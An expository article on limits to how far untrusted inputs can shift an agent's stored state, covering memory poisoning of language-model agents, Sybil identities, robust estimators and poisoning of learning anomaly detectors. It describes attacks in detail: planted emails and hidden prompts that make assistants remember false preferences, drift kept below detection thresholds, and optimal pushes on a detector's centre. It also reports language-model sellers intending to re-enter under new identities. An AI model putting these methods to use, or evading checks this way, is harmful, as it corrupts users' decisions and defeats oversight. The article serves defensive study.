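# Bounding how far untrusted inputs can move an agent's persistent state

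## How public input changes what an agent remembers

An agent is a program that takes in information and acts on it, usually on somebody's behalf. Agents range from simple spam filters to more capable assistants, built on large language models, that read their users' email and book travel. Many agents have persistent state, which is information they keep from one occasion to the next, such as notes, records of past conversations, a user profile, a score for each supplier, or the parameters of a statistical model. This state is useful because it changes with experience, but much of an agent's experience consists of web pages, public messages, ratings and tool outputs that strangers can write or influence. This untrusted input therefore gives strangers some influence over what the agent does later.

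Security researchers use "poisoning" to mean the deliberate corruption of stored state. An attacker can plant one glaring falsehood, which a filter may well catch, or send many small inputs that are each acceptable alone but whose effects add up. Statisticians, designers of intrusion detectors and builders of recommender systems have worked out limits on how far such an attack can shift the state. Some of these limits hold however long the attack lasts, while others only slow it down.

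### From a web page to a later decision

Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, a benchmark for poisoned memory in language-model agents, write the cycle down in two equations. The agent works in sessions, one task per session. Before session $t$ it retrieves:

$$c_t = \rho(M_{t-1}, x_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the user's request, $M_{t-1}$ is the memory as the previous session left it, and $c_t$ is whatever the retrieval method $\rho$ picks out. The agent reads $c_t$ together with the request, calls its tools and does the task. Then it writes:

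$$M_t = U(M_{t-1}, \tau_t)$$

The session record, $\tau_t$, includes everything the tools returned, and $U$ covers any summarising, extracting and merging by the memory system. So a sentence in a stranger's email becomes part of $\tau_t$, may survive $U$ in some form, and may come back through $\rho$ in an unrelated session. Yang and colleagues give the example of an email that falsely states that the user wants outgoing invoices forwarded to a certain address. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, but one with memory might store the false preference and leak every invoice from then on, even though the attacker acted only once.

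How outside text affects an agent's memory depends largely on what triggers the write. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes four channels. The text may explicitly tell the agent to remember something, the developer's standing instructions may tell the agent to save whatever seems relevant, the agent may condense a long history when its working space fills up, or it may turn a completed task into a reusable procedure. The last three don't require text that looks like an instruction. A plausible false statement is enough when the model judges relevance for itself, and when the agent condenses a history, repetition across several inputs makes a claim look important. Rewriting can also make a claim sound more certain. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) recounts an experiment in which a user made a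 claim in one session and the agent's notes sometimes stated it more confidently than the user had.

Some companies already try to change what assistants remember in order to advertise. Over 60 days, Microsoft (2026) found 50 distinct prompts from 31 companies in links in email traffic, hidden behind "Summarize with AI" buttons. Clicking a button opens the user's assistant with a prompt already filled in, which tells it to summarise the page and remember the company as a trusted source. The technique's effectiveness varied between assistants and over time. Microsoft illustrates the danger with a hypothetical finance chief who clicks such a button, forgets about it, and weeks later asks the assistant which cloud vendor to choose.

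The same cycle occurs when the memory is a number. An intrusion detector that keeps learning writes to memory by averaging each new observation into its estimate of normal traffic, and it reads that estimate to flag unusual traffic.

### What the attacker can send, and what it knows

*Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2012) assumes that an attacker can send new data but cannot change what the detector has already stored. It also assumes that the attacker knows the algorithm and the detector's exact current state. Assuming knowledge of the algorithm follows Kerckhoffs's principle from cryptography, which says that security must not depend on keeping the method secret. Assuming knowledge of the state is reasonable in practice because an attacker who listens to the same traffic can train nearly the same model.

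Dash and colleagues assume far less. Their attacker plants text in pages, documents and emails without knowing which model will read it or what the memory contains. That is a sensible choice for demonstrating attacks, because an attack that works without this knowledge will also work with it. But a bound that depends on the attacker's ignorance fails once the attacker learns these things, so a useful bound assumes full knowledge and relies on some other restriction.

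Kloft and Laskov suggest several constraints on an attacker: the percentage of traffic it controls (the attacker share), the amount of data it must inject, the size of each manipulation, and the number of false alarms it can cause before somebody notices. The attacker share matters because input from honest senders keeps moving the state back, and the bound on their detector depends on this share. But limiting an attacker's share of the inputs, or setting a quota for each sender, works only if the system can tell senders apart.

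An agent often cannot tell whether one attacker controls many of the accounts or sources it hears from. These are called Sybil identities, after Douceur's *The Sybil Attack*, a 2002 paper on peer-to-peer networks. The paper considers systems where no central authority vouches for identities and each newcomer must instead prove its resources, say by solving a computational puzzle. It shows that an attacker with $\rho$ times the resources of the weakest legitimate participant can hold $\rho$ identities if the system tests everyone at the same moment. If the system tests newcomers one after another, the attacker can reuse the same machine for each puzzle and create unlimited identities. An agent that meets its sources over months has this second problem. A fee for each identity would work better than a puzzle, since the attacker cannot spend the same money twice.

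Agents that can easily get new identities can also escape punishment. *SuperLocalMemory* (2026), a shared memory for groups of agents, starts every agent at a trust of 1.0 and blocks it from writing once its trust falls below 0.3. A blocked agent that can return under a new name starts again at 1.0. The sellers in the simulated marketplace of *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) were language models that had not been instructed to do this, but probes detected an intention to re-enter under a new identity at a rate of 63%.

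Many alarms react to the speed of change, which a patient attacker can choose. *The Boiling Frog Threshold* (2026) reports tests of three families of detectors in four simulated environments that drifted gradually. In every combination, the detection rate jumped from about 0% to about 100% over a narrow range of drift intensities. The location of that range depended on the detector's settings and the noise in the environment. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, a defender should assume that the attacker knows both and can keep the drift just below that range.

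### Displacement, per-step bounds and long-run bounds

Let $s_t$ be the stored state at time $t$, and let $h_t$ be the state that honest input alone would have produced. The displacement is the distance between them:

$$d_t = \lVert s_t - h_t \rVert$$

Nobody can observe $h_t$ while an attack is under way, so in practice researchers measure from a stand-in. Kloft and Laskov measure from the starting point. Their detector stores a centre $c_i$ and accepts whatever falls within a radius $r$ of it, and they define the relative displacement after $i$ steps as

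$$D_i = \frac{(c_i - c_0)\cdot a}{r}$$

where $a$ is the direction in which the attacker wants to push. This works because, in their model, honest data centre on $c_0$ and would on average leave the centre where it was. For text, *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) converts the current memory and a reference record into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning, and takes the distance between the two. That figure also rises when nobody is attacking, because each round of lossy summarising shifts the text a little. It measures drift from all causes together.

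A per-step bound is a limit $c$ on how much one input or update can change the state. The usual way to get one is clipping, which cuts an oversized contribution down to a fixed maximum. If contributions simply add up, $k$ hostile inputs can move the state by $ck$, which grows for as long as the attacker keeps sending them. A long-run bound is a number $B$ such that $d_t \le B$ at every time $t$, whatever the attacker sends.

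*From Admission to Invariants (2026)* simulates three kinds of drift in agents that act on delegated authority. Each simulation ran for 1,000 steps with a check on every step. No check ever fired, but the measured deviation from a frozen reference climbed to about 0.23 in two of the simulations and 0.39 in the third, and it was still rising at the end. Similarly, Lin and colleagues say that, in text, a cluster of slightly biased memories may change what an agent does long before any one of them trips a safety classifier.

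### A vendor's trust score

A company's purchasing agent might store a trust score of 0.2 for a vendor and place orders with that vendor once the score reaches 0.8. Public reviews update the score, and in the worst case the vendor writes all of them.

Suppose each review can move the agent's stored value by at most 0.01. The vendor needs to move it by 0.6, which takes 60 reviews, or 120 if the cap is halved. The cap would stop the vendor if something also limited it to fewer than 60 reviews in total, but nothing does, because the vendor can freely open new accounts.

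Now let each update also close 5% of the gap between the score and a fixed reference of 0.2. Write $x_t$ for the distance above 0.2. Under the strongest possible attack,

$$x_{t+1} = 0.95\,x_t + 0.01, \qquad\text{so}\qquad x_t = 0.2\,(1 - 0.95^t)$$

The score is about 0.30 after 14 reviews and 0.39 after 60, and it never passes 0.4. At 0.4 the pull is 5% of the 0.2 displacement, or 0.01, which cancels the largest push the vendor can make. In general, a cap of $c$ and a pull of strength $\lambda$ limit the displacement to $c/\lambda$. Control theorists call a system input-to-state stable if inputs of limited size can only produce a deviation of limited size, a property the cap alone does not provide. Sontag's *Input to State Stability and Related Notions* covers this property.

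The pull must be strong enough to keep the ceiling below the threshold, which here means more than 0.01/0.6, or about 1.7% per update. At 1%, the formula gives a ceiling of 1.2, so the pull only delays the vendor, which reaches 0.8 in 92 reviews instead of 60.

Making the steps smaller as history accumulates slows the change but does not bound it. SuperLocalMemory shrinks them by dividing each change in trust by $1 + 0.01n$, where $n$ is the number of signals the agent has already given. With the same damping, the vendor's score would reach 0.8 after about 82 reviews. Like the terms of the harmonic series, the steps shrink too slowly for their sum to stay finite, so enough reviews will move the score past any threshold.

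It also matters whether the pull is applied with each update or at a fixed rate over time. In *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), trust decays towards a neutral 0.5 with a half-life of 30 days, which closes about 2.3% of the gap each day however many inputs arrive. Apart from this decay, trust in that system changes only when an outside judge rules an agent right or wrong, so a flood of reviews would not affect it. If the vendor's score were pulled towards 0.2 at the same rate, one capped review a day would take it no higher than about 0.64, but two a day would take it past 0.8 in about 50 days. A time-based pull therefore also needs a limit on the rate of input, and an attacker could again use Sybil identities to get around a per-account limit.

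Finally, the reference must be something the attacker cannot change. If the agent periodically reset the reference to the current score, the vendor could raise the score towards 0.4, wait for the reset, raise it towards 0.6, and so on.

### What a bound costs

Suppose the vendor has improved and now deserves a score of 0.9. Honest customers report this through the same channel, under the same cap, so the score still stays below 0.4. A cap that keeps attackers from moving the agent's state also keeps honest reports from moving it, at least when both arrive through the same channel and look alike.

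Resnick and Sami, in their 2008 letter *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, note the extreme case of a recommender that is perfectly secure because it throws away all ratings. They also proved that some loss is unavoidable. Any recommender that caps the total damage from $n$ fake identities must, in the worst case, discard information from every genuine rater, and the amount grows with the logarithm of $n$. Against unlimited identities, it would have to discard everything. This happens because a well-informed newcomer and a random guesser look the same until they have rated a good many items, so any limit on the guesser also applies to the newcomer. Kloft and Laskov raise a similar objection to a detector that never forgets old data. It is very hard to push off course, but it loses the benefit of learning because it can no longer adjust to legitimate changes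 in traffic.

A defence's success rate against attacks means little by itself, because an agent that froze its memory would resist every attack but also miss every genuine change in its user's preferences. *CAPTURE* (2026), a study of agents that remember their users' preferences, scores each method on both 192 poisoning attempts and 132 genuine changes. A defence can reduce the trade-off between the two only when the agent has some information that the attacker cannot fake, such as a reliable record of where an item came from or an answer from the user.

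Three questions therefore apply to any defence of persistent state: what it bounds, who must be honest for the bound to hold, and what happens over time. With the 5% pull, the vendor's score stays within 0.2 of the reference. This holds even if every reviewer is dishonest, as long as whoever sets the reference is honest. The bound is still 0.2 after ten million reviews, whereas with the cap alone, the agent starts placing orders after the sixtieth.

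## Mean, median and clipped average: influence functions and breakdown points

The vendor's score stayed below 0.4 because every update pulled it back towards a fixed reference. Often an agent has no such reference because it has to learn the quantity, such as a supplier's usual delivery time, from the reports themselves. Honest reports can then pull the estimate back, if the agent combines reports so that a few hostile ones can't outweigh the honest ones. Robust statistics, a field that dates from the 1960s, studies which methods do this and how well.

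### Seven honest reports and a few hostile ones

Suppose seven customers honestly report that delivery took 8, 9, 9, 10, 11, 11 and 12 days. The mean and the median are both 10. An attacker adds one report of 1000 days. The mean rises to 133.75, while the median rises to 10.5, halfway between the two middle values. With six such reports, the median is 12, the largest honest value. With seven, the two middle values are 12 and 1000, so the median is 506.

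A trimmed mean sorts the reports, drops a fixed fraction from each end and averages the rest. Trimming 25% from each end, rounded down to a whole number of reports, removes two of the eight reports at each end and leaves 9, 10, 11 and 11, with a mean of 10.25. If the attacker sends six reports, there are thirteen in total and the rule drops three from each end. Three reports of 1000 remain, and the estimate is about 435.

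The clipped average that Peter Huber proposed keeps every report but limits its pull. The ordinary mean is the value $T$ at which the distances $x_i - T$ add up to zero. Huber's estimator first cuts each distance to at most $k$ in either direction:

$$\sum_i \psi_k(x_i - T) = 0, \qquad \psi_k(u) = \min\{k, \max(-k, u)\}$$

With $k = 1$ day, a report of 1000 has no more influence on the estimate than a report one day above $T$. One hostile report moves the estimate to 10.33, and six move it to 12. With seven hostile and seven honest reports, their influences cancel at every value from 13 to 999, and the midpoint of that range is again 506.

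The clipping here is relative to $T$, which the reports themselves determine. An agent could instead clip every report to a fixed range, say 5 to 15 days, and take the mean. No number of hostile reports could then push the estimate past 15. But the estimate would also stay at or below 15 if deliveries really started to take 20 days, the same drawback that the vendor's fixed reference had.

Deleting extreme values before averaging can miss some of them. Loh (2025), in *Short course on robust statistics*, warns that outliers can be hard to recognise without a fairly robust estimate to begin with, and that several outliers can mask one another. In a small sample, even a single outlier can go undetected. The eight reports above have a standard deviation of 350, so the report of 1000 is only 2.5 standard deviations above their mean, and a rule that deletes values more than three standard deviations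 from the mean would keep it. No value among eight can be more than about 2.5 standard deviations from their mean, because an extreme value shifts the mean towards itself and inflates the standard deviation.

### The influence function

Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, studied what is essentially the first derivative of an estimator. The estimator $T$ is treated as a function of the whole distribution $F$ of reports. Mix in a tiny share $t$ of reports that all have the value $x$, written $\Delta_x$, and the influence function is the rate at which the estimate moves:

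$$IF(x; T, F) = \lim_{t \to 0} \frac{T\big((1-t)F + t\Delta_x\big) - T(F)}{t}$$

For the mean this works out as $x$ minus the mean, so a report twice as far away has twice the effect, without limit. For the median $m$, Loh derives

$$IF(x) = \frac{\operatorname{sign}(x - m)}{2f(m)}$$

where $f(m)$ is the density of honest reports at the median. Only the side on which a report falls matters. The density matters too, because the median moves further when few honest reports lie close to it.

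The largest absolute value of the influence function is the gross-error sensitivity. For normally distributed reports, it is about 1.25 standard deviations for the median, so a 1% share of hostile reports moves the median by roughly 0.0125 standard deviations. For Huber's estimator, it is $k$ divided by the proportion of honest reports within $k$ of the centre. The trimmed mean's influence function is also bounded, but it doesn't fall to zero for reports the rule discards. An extremely high report takes a place in the trimmed tail, so a fairly high honest report that would have been dropped stays in the average.

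For an agent's memory, a rough counterpart is to remove one stored item and see how the agent's answer changes.

### Breakdown point and maximum bias

The breakdown point measures an estimate's resistance to large attacks. In the form Loh uses, it is the largest fraction $m/n$ of reports that an attacker can replace with any values without being able to move the estimate arbitrarily far. It is 0 for the mean and $\lfloor (n-1)/2 \rfloor / n$ for the median, so the median of our seven reports tolerates three replacements. *The Breakdown Point*, by Davies and Gather, traces the concept to Hampel's work of 1968 and 1971, and the finite-sample version to Donoho in 1982 and Donoho and Huber in 1983.

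An attacker on an open channel usually adds reports and cannot delete honest ones. With seven honest reports, the median stays bounded if the attacker adds six hostile ones, but can be moved arbitrarily far if the attacker adds seven. For large samples, both ways of counting give a breakdown point near one half, the highest possible for a translation-invariant estimator, meaning one whose estimate shifts by a constant when that constant is added to every report. A trimmed mean that drops a fraction $\alpha$ from each end has a breakdown point of $\alpha$. Huber (1984), in *Finite Sample Breakdown of M- and P-Estimators*, proved that the breakdown point is one half whenever the estimator minimises a symmetric loss whose derivative $\psi$ is bounded and monotone. The clipped average meets these conditions, so its breakdown point is also one half.

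When inputs are bounded, an attacker can't move their mean arbitrarily far, so the breakdown point needs a different test. *Adaptive and Robust Cost-Aware Proof of Quality for Decentralized LLM Inference Networks* (Tian, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes a network in which evaluator programs score a language model's answers from 0 to 10, and a consensus of the scores determines who gets paid. If honest evaluators give a poor answer 2 and hostile ones give it 10, the mean reaches 5 once the attacker supplies 37.5% of the scores, while the median stays at 2 until the attacker supplies half. Hampel wrote that the breakdown point should be a flexible tool, adapted to the problem. For an agent with a decision threshold, it is more useful to define the breakdown point as the smallest share of inputs an attacker must supply to move the agent's state across that threshold.

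Even far below its breakdown point an estimator can be badly wrong, and maximum bias measures by how much. It uses Huber's contamination model, in which reports come from

$$F = (1-\varepsilon)F_0 + \varepsilon H$$

Here $F_0$ is the honest distribution, $\varepsilon$ is the attacker share and $H$ is any distribution the attacker likes. The maximum bias is the largest distance, over every choice of $H$, between the estimate and the honest centre, once the sample is large enough for random noise to vanish. Against the median, the attacker does best by putting all its reports on one side. The median then sits at the point $b$ where honest reports alone make up half of the total:

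$$(1-\varepsilon)F_0(b) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

For normal data this is 0.14 standard deviations at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, 0.43 at 0.25 and 0.97 at 0.4.

Loh also shows that no translation-invariant estimator has a smaller maximum bias than the median when the honest distribution is symmetric with a single peak. Take $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and honest reports centred on 0. The attacker controls a tenth of the reports and can choose them so that all the reports together form a symmetric distribution around 0.14. It can also choose them to give a distribution of the same shape around −0.14. A translation-invariant estimator must give answers 0.28 apart in the two cases, although the truth is 0 in both, so at least one answer is wrong by 0.14 or more.

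Collecting more reports doesn't remove this error. Random noise in the median shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, and after about 80 reports it is smaller than the error of 0.14 that an attacker who controls a tenth of the reports can cause.

The table compares the four estimators for normally distributed honest data, in standard deviations. The table uses $k = 0.67$ for Huber's estimator, which is close to the one-day limit in the delivery example. The last column gives the number of extra reports each estimator needs to match the mean's precision when nobody attacks.

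| Estimator | Gross-error sensitivity | Breakdown point (large samples) | Maximum bias at a 10% share | Extra reports needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | unlimited | 0 | unlimited | none |
| 25% trimmed mean | 1.35 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 20% |
| Huber's estimator | 1.35 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 20% |
| Median | 1.25 | 0.5 | 0.14 | 57% |

Choosing $k$ trades precision against bias. A very large $k$ gives the mean, and a very small $k$ the median. For an agent that receives thousands of reports, the median's lower precision hardly matters, because averaging over that many reports reduces the noise but not the attacker's bias.

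### Why bounded influence is not enough

The trimmed mean and Huber's estimator in the table have the same influence function, which rises in a straight line up to 0.67 standard deviations from the centre and is flat beyond it. With a 24% attacker share, their maximum biases are still similar, at 0.50 and 0.44. At 26%, an attacker can move the trimmed mean arbitrarily far, while Huber's estimator is off by at most 0.49. The influence function doesn't show that the trimmed mean breaks down at an attacker share of 25% and Huber's estimator at 50%.

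This is because the influence function is a derivative, taken at the uncontaminated distribution as the hostile share goes to zero. *A theoretical framework for M-posteriors* (2025), reviewing the classical theory, states that a bounded influence function guarantees a bounded *approximate* bias near that distribution. According to a rule of thumb from a textbook by Hampel and colleagues, reproduced in Loh's notes, a straight-line extrapolation is quite accurate up to a quarter of the breakdown point and still usable up to half of it. For the median, those limits are attacker shares of 12.5% and 25%. The extrapolation predicts biases of 0.16 and 0.31 there, against true values of 0.18 and 0.43, so it already underestimates the bias at the edge of its usable range. At a share of 40%, it predicts 0.50 and the true value is 0.97.

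In a batch, the attacker's share is fixed once the batch is complete. But an agent that updates a stored value and discards each report starts each update from the previous result, so small steps can add up, as they did for the vendor when only the cap applied. Whether the value stops moving depends on the effect of honest reports that arrive in the meantime, which the influence function doesn't describe.

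### From a batch to a stream

An agent can track a median without storing old reports. When a report $y_t$ arrives, it moves its stored value $x_t$ towards it by a fixed step $\eta$:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \eta\,\operatorname{sign}(y_t - x_t)$$

Suppose the attacker supplies a share $\varepsilon$ of the stream and always reports something above $x_t$. How far above makes no difference. Honest reports come from a continuous distribution $F$ and don't depend on $x_t$. The next step is then downward with probability $(1-\varepsilon)F(x)$ and upward otherwise, so the average movement is

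$$\eta\,\big[1 - 2(1-\varepsilon)F(x)\big]$$

This is zero where

$$F(x) = \frac{1}{2(1-\varepsilon)}$$

That is the equation for the median's maximum bias. Upward steps are more common below this resting point and downward steps are more common above it, so the value returns to it from either side. With normal data and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the resting point is 0.14 standard deviations too high. Of every 1,000 reports that arrive when the value is there, 100 come from the attacker and move it up, 400 honest ones also move it up, and 500 honest ones move it down. This balance stays the same even if the attacker continues for ten million reports.

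The results of the delivery example are the same when the reports arrive as a stream. If honest reports keep repeating the seven values and the attacker supplies 6 of every 13 reports, the stored value settles at 12. If the attacker supplies exactly half, there is no net pull back down once the value is above 12, and it wanders. If the attacker's share $\varepsilon$ is more than half, the value climbs indefinitely, at a rate that approaches $\eta(2\varepsilon - 1)$ per report.

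A running mean, $x_{t+1} = x_t + \eta(y_t - x_t)$, also has a resting point, but an attacker can put it anywhere. If honest reports average 10 and a tenth of all reports are 1000, the value settles at 109. Clipping the difference $y_t - x_t$ at $k$ makes the rule a running version of Huber's estimator, and the value settles at that estimator's maximum bias.

Bounded steps and a steady supply of honest reports together bound the value's long-run average position, although the value still fluctuates around that average. With steps of 0.01 standard deviations, the fluctuations are typically about 0.08 standard deviations. Smaller steps reduce them but also slow the agent's response to real change.

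The timing of the attacker's reports matters more. An attacker limited to a tenth of every 1,000 reports could send all 100 in a row and raise the value by a standard deviation before honest reports brought it down. If honest customers stop reporting overnight, the attacker sends 100% of the reports until morning. The limit on the attacker's share therefore has to hold over short stretches as well as on average.

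### When honest reporters copy the published value

The derivation assumed that honest reports don't depend on $x$. If the agent publishes its value, some honest people will simply repeat it. A report equal to $x$ produces no step at all, so those reporters drop out of the balance. With a fraction $c$ of honest reporters copying, the resting point becomes

$$F(x) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\varepsilon}{2(1-\varepsilon)(1-c)}$$

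If an attacker controls a tenth of the reports, the displacement is 0.14 standard deviations when no honest participants copy, 0.28 when half do and 0.76 when four fifths do. When eight ninths copy, the independent honest reports and the hostile ones are equal in number, and the displacement is no longer bounded, even though 90% of participants are honest.

Honest opinion may also shift without anyone copying. Customers who read that delivery takes 12 days may remember their own wait as longer. Suppose the centre of honest opinion moves by a fraction $\beta$ of any displacement in the published value, while its spread stays the same. The resting displacement is then the original one divided by $1-\beta$. At $\beta = 0.9$ it is 1.4 standard deviations instead of 0.14. At $\beta = 1$ there is no resting point, and the value rises by an average of $\varepsilon\eta$ per report for as long as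 the attack lasts.

Payment rules can encourage copying. In Tian and colleagues' network, an evaluator earns more the closer its score is to the consensus. This penalises outlying scores, but an evaluator that can predict the consensus does best by reporting its prediction, even when its own judgment differs. A designer would want to keep the restoring pull by collecting reports before publishing the value, or by paying for agreement with something other than the consensus.

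### When the filter moves with the value

Many systems discard reports that are too far from the stored value. An honest report that is discarded has no effect, whereas clipping would still let it move the value by the maximum allowed amount. If the acceptance window is centred on the stored value, an attacker can always get a report accepted by placing it slightly above that value. As the stored value rises, the window moves up with it, and more honest reports fall below the window.

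If honest reports are normally distributed and the streaming median accepts only reports within one standard deviation of its current value, an attacker who sends a tenth of all reports can hold the value 0.38 standard deviations too high, up from 0.14 without the filter. The pull of honest reports back toward the correct value is strongest at a displacement of about 1.1 standard deviations, then weakens because the agent rejects most of the reports that would correct it. Beyond about 2.0, the pull is weaker than this attacker's push, and the value doesn't return while the attack continues. A burst of hostile reports could move it that far. An attacker who sends more than about 17% of all reports doesn't need a burst, because its push exceeds the strongest pull from honest reports. Without the filter, it would need to send half of all reports. A mean with a moving acceptance region, as in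 a detector that learns normal traffic, has a similar weakness.

Trust weights can have a milder form of this problem. Tian and colleagues test the median and the trimmed mean as ways to combine scores, and find that these robust rules track a proxy for true quality better than simple averaging. Because persistent adversaries can still bias a consensus, they also test a weighted mean in which each evaluator's weight changes with its distance from the consensus. The weight rises when the distance is less than 5 points (half the scale) and falls when it is greater, but stays between a fixed floor and ceiling.

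A hostile evaluator would soon lose its weight if it added 10 points to every poor answer, but not if it added 4, provided that the honest evaluators roughly agree. The consensus lies between their scores and the hostile one, so the hostile score is at most about 4 points from it, and the hostile evaluator gains trust in every round. Honest evaluators gain trust faster, but all evaluators stop at the same ceiling. Once they reach it, the weighted mean is an ordinary mean, and an attacker who controls a tenth of the evaluators keeps the consensus on poor answers 0.4 points too high.

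## An anomaly detector that learns from the traffic it watches

An anomaly detector learns what normal input looks like and flags anything that differs too much from it. Unlike a list of known attack patterns, it can catch new attacks. Normal traffic changes with the time of day and the software people use, so many detectors keep learning after installation from input they have just accepted as normal. These detectors therefore use the moving filter described above, usually with something closer to a mean than a median.

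Such detectors are still in use. *Candidate Comparability Before Promotion* (2026) describes a line of intrusion detectors that adapt online or on a schedule, and mentions a self-updating malware detector that got worse as it retrained on its own unverified labels. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) reviews attacks on neural-network detectors in factories and utilities, which mainly exploited the detectors' continual training. Kloft and Laskov chose a much simpler detector and proved how far an attacker can move it.

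### One centre and one radius

The detector turns each incoming request into a point $x$, for example by counting the short byte sequences in it. It stores a centre $c$, which is the mean of past points, and a radius $r$. If $x$ lies within $r$ of the centre, the detector accepts it and moves the centre slightly towards it. Otherwise it raises an alarm and leaves the centre unchanged. The operator sets a fixed $r$ by hand, partly because an attacker could poison a radius learned from traffic as well as the centre.

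The attacker has an exploit, a request that would take over the server, at a point $A$ outside the accepted region. If the attacker sends enough acceptable requests to move the centre to within $r$ of $A$, the detector lets the exploit through. The centre must therefore move by the exploit's original distance from the edge of the region.

Each accepted point changes the centre by

$$c_{i+1} = c_i + \frac{1}{m}\,(x_{i+1} - c_i)$$

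If the detector started with $n$ honest points and has unlimited memory, $m$ counts every point so far, including the new one, so it is $n+i+1$. With a fixed window, $m$ stays at $n$ and old points gradually lose their weight.

Any point that the detector accepts has the form $c_i + b$, where $b$ is no longer than $r$. Let $a$ be the direction from the original centre to the exploit, as a vector of length 1. The displacement in radii then grows by

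$$D_{i+1} - D_i = \frac{1}{m}\cdot\frac{b\cdot a}{r} \le \frac{1}{m}$$

The increase is largest when $b = ra$, so the attacker does best by placing each point on the edge of the accepted region, in the direction of the exploit. The region moves with the centre, so the next point can go a little further out. The step size doesn't depend on the centre's position, so taking the largest step now doesn't make later steps smaller.

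### Logarithmic, linear and constant growth

Suppose first that the attacker sends all the traffic. With unlimited memory, the steps are $1/(n+1)$, $1/(n+2)$ and so on, and their sum after $i$ hostile points is

$$D_i = \sum_{k=1}^{i}\frac{1}{n+k} \le \ln\!\left(1+\frac{i}{n}\right)$$

Nelson and Joseph obtained this logarithmic result in *Bounding an Attack's Complexity for a Simple Learning Model* (2006), and Barreno, Nelson and colleagues discuss the same detector in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*. Solving the formula for the number of points shows that the attacker needs $i \ge n(e^{D}-1)$, which grows exponentially with the distance $D$. If $n = 1000$, moving the detector one radius takes about 1,700 hostile points, and moving it ten radii takes about 22 million. The displacement still has no upper bound because, as with the vendor's damped score, the steps shrink too slowly to keep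 their sum finite.

With a fixed window every step is $1/n$, so

$$D_i = \frac{i}{n}$$

Moving the centre by one radius now takes 1,000 points, and moving it by ten radii takes 10,000. The fixed window lets the detector follow real changes in traffic, but it also lets the attacker move the centre at a constant speed.

Changing how the window discards old data doesn't fix this. Dropping the oldest point or a random one also gives linear growth. Kloft and Laskov had some hope for dropping the stored point nearest to the new one, because this keeps the stored set varied. But when they simulated it with 100 stored points and 500 hostile ones, in 2 to 100 dimensions, the displacement still grew linearly, and in high dimensions it grew faster than with the plain window. Each hostile point gains roughly the distance to the stored point it replaces, and in high dimensions even the nearest neighbour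 is far away. A rough geometric estimate of that distance is $n^{-1/d}$ radii for $n$ stored points in $d$ dimensions, which for 100 points is 0.1 in two dimensions and 0.95 in a hundred.

Now let honest traffic arrive as well. Each arrival comes from the attacker with probability $\nu$, the attacker share, and otherwise from honest senders whose points average to the original centre. Assume for the moment that the detector accepts every honest point. A hostile point pushes the centre out by $1/n$, and an honest one pulls it back by $D_i/n$ on average. The expected displacement therefore follows

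$$E(D_{i+1}) - E(D_i) = \frac{\nu}{n} - \frac{1-\nu}{n}\,E(D_i)$$

Starting from zero, this adds up to

$$E(D_i) = \left[1-\left(1-\frac{1-\nu}{n}\right)^{i}\right]\frac{\nu}{1-\nu} \le \frac{\nu}{1-\nu}$$

where $i$ now counts all arrivals, honest ones included. This is the vendor's ceiling $c/\lambda$ again, with an average push of $\nu/n$ and a pull of strength $(1-\nu)/n$. The window size cancels, so a larger window makes the attack slower but leaves its ceiling where it was.

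The table gives the displacement in radii for $n = 1000$.

| Arrivals | Unlimited memory, all hostile | Fixed window, all hostile | Fixed window, half hostile | Fixed window, 5% hostile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.69 | 1 | 0.39 | 0.032 |
| 5,000 | 1.79 | 5 | 0.92 | 0.052 |
| 10,000 | 2.40 | 10 | 0.99 | 0.053 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.91 | 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.053 |

Kloft and Laskov simulated the 5% case with a window of 100,000 and 500,000 arrivals, and the average of ten runs followed the formula closely.

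Their proof considers an attacker who takes the largest possible step every time. A later method also covers attackers who watch the detector and plan ahead. Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, start from any function $\lambda$ of the stored state. Suppose that, whatever the attacker sends, the expected value of $\lambda$ after the next update, plus the damage now, exceeds the present value of $\lambda$ by at most $B$. Then the long-run average damage is at most $B$, because the changes in $\lambda$ cancel out over time. For the centroid detector, take the damage to be $D$ itself and set $\lambda(D) = nD/(1-\nu)$. This gives

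$$E[\lambda(D_{i+1})] + D_i - \lambda(D_i) \le \frac{\nu}{1-\nu}$$

so no strategy, however patient, can keep the average displacement above the same ceiling.

In their example of estimating a mean, Bose and colleagues confine hostile points to a fixed region around the honest mean. If the detector's region were also fixed, the furthest an attacker could move the centre would fall from $\nu/(1-\nu)$ to $\nu$ radii. At a 50% share, that is half a radius instead of a whole one, and even an attacker who sent all the traffic could move the centre at most one radius. But a fixed region would keep rejecting honest traffic that had moved outside it.

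### Rejected honest traffic no longer pulls back

The constant ceiling depends on the detector accepting every honest point. As with the filtered median, this stops being true once the centre moves, because the detector starts to reject the honest points that would pull the centre back most strongly.

A one-dimensional example shows how much this matters. Let the radius be 1 and let honest points spread evenly between −1 and 1. When the centre has moved to $D$, the detector rejects honest points between −1 and $D-1$, which is a share $D/2$ of them. Averaged over all honest arrivals, with rejected ones counting as zero, the pull falls from $D$ to

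$$\frac{D(2-D)}{4}$$

For small displacements this is about half the original pull, so an attacker with 5% of the traffic can hold the centre at 0.11 instead of 0.053. The pull peaks at 0.25 when $D = 1$ and then weakens. An attacker with more than a fifth of the traffic pushes harder than that peak and can move the centre without limit, so the ceiling of 1 for an attacker with half the traffic no longer applies. Past $D = 2$ the detector rejects all the honest traffic and learns only from the attacker.

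Honest data usually thin out towards the edge, which makes the attack harder. If they are normally distributed in one dimension and the radius admits 99.9% of them, the attacker needs about 34% of the traffic to escape, instead of 20%.

### Resetting when false alarms rise

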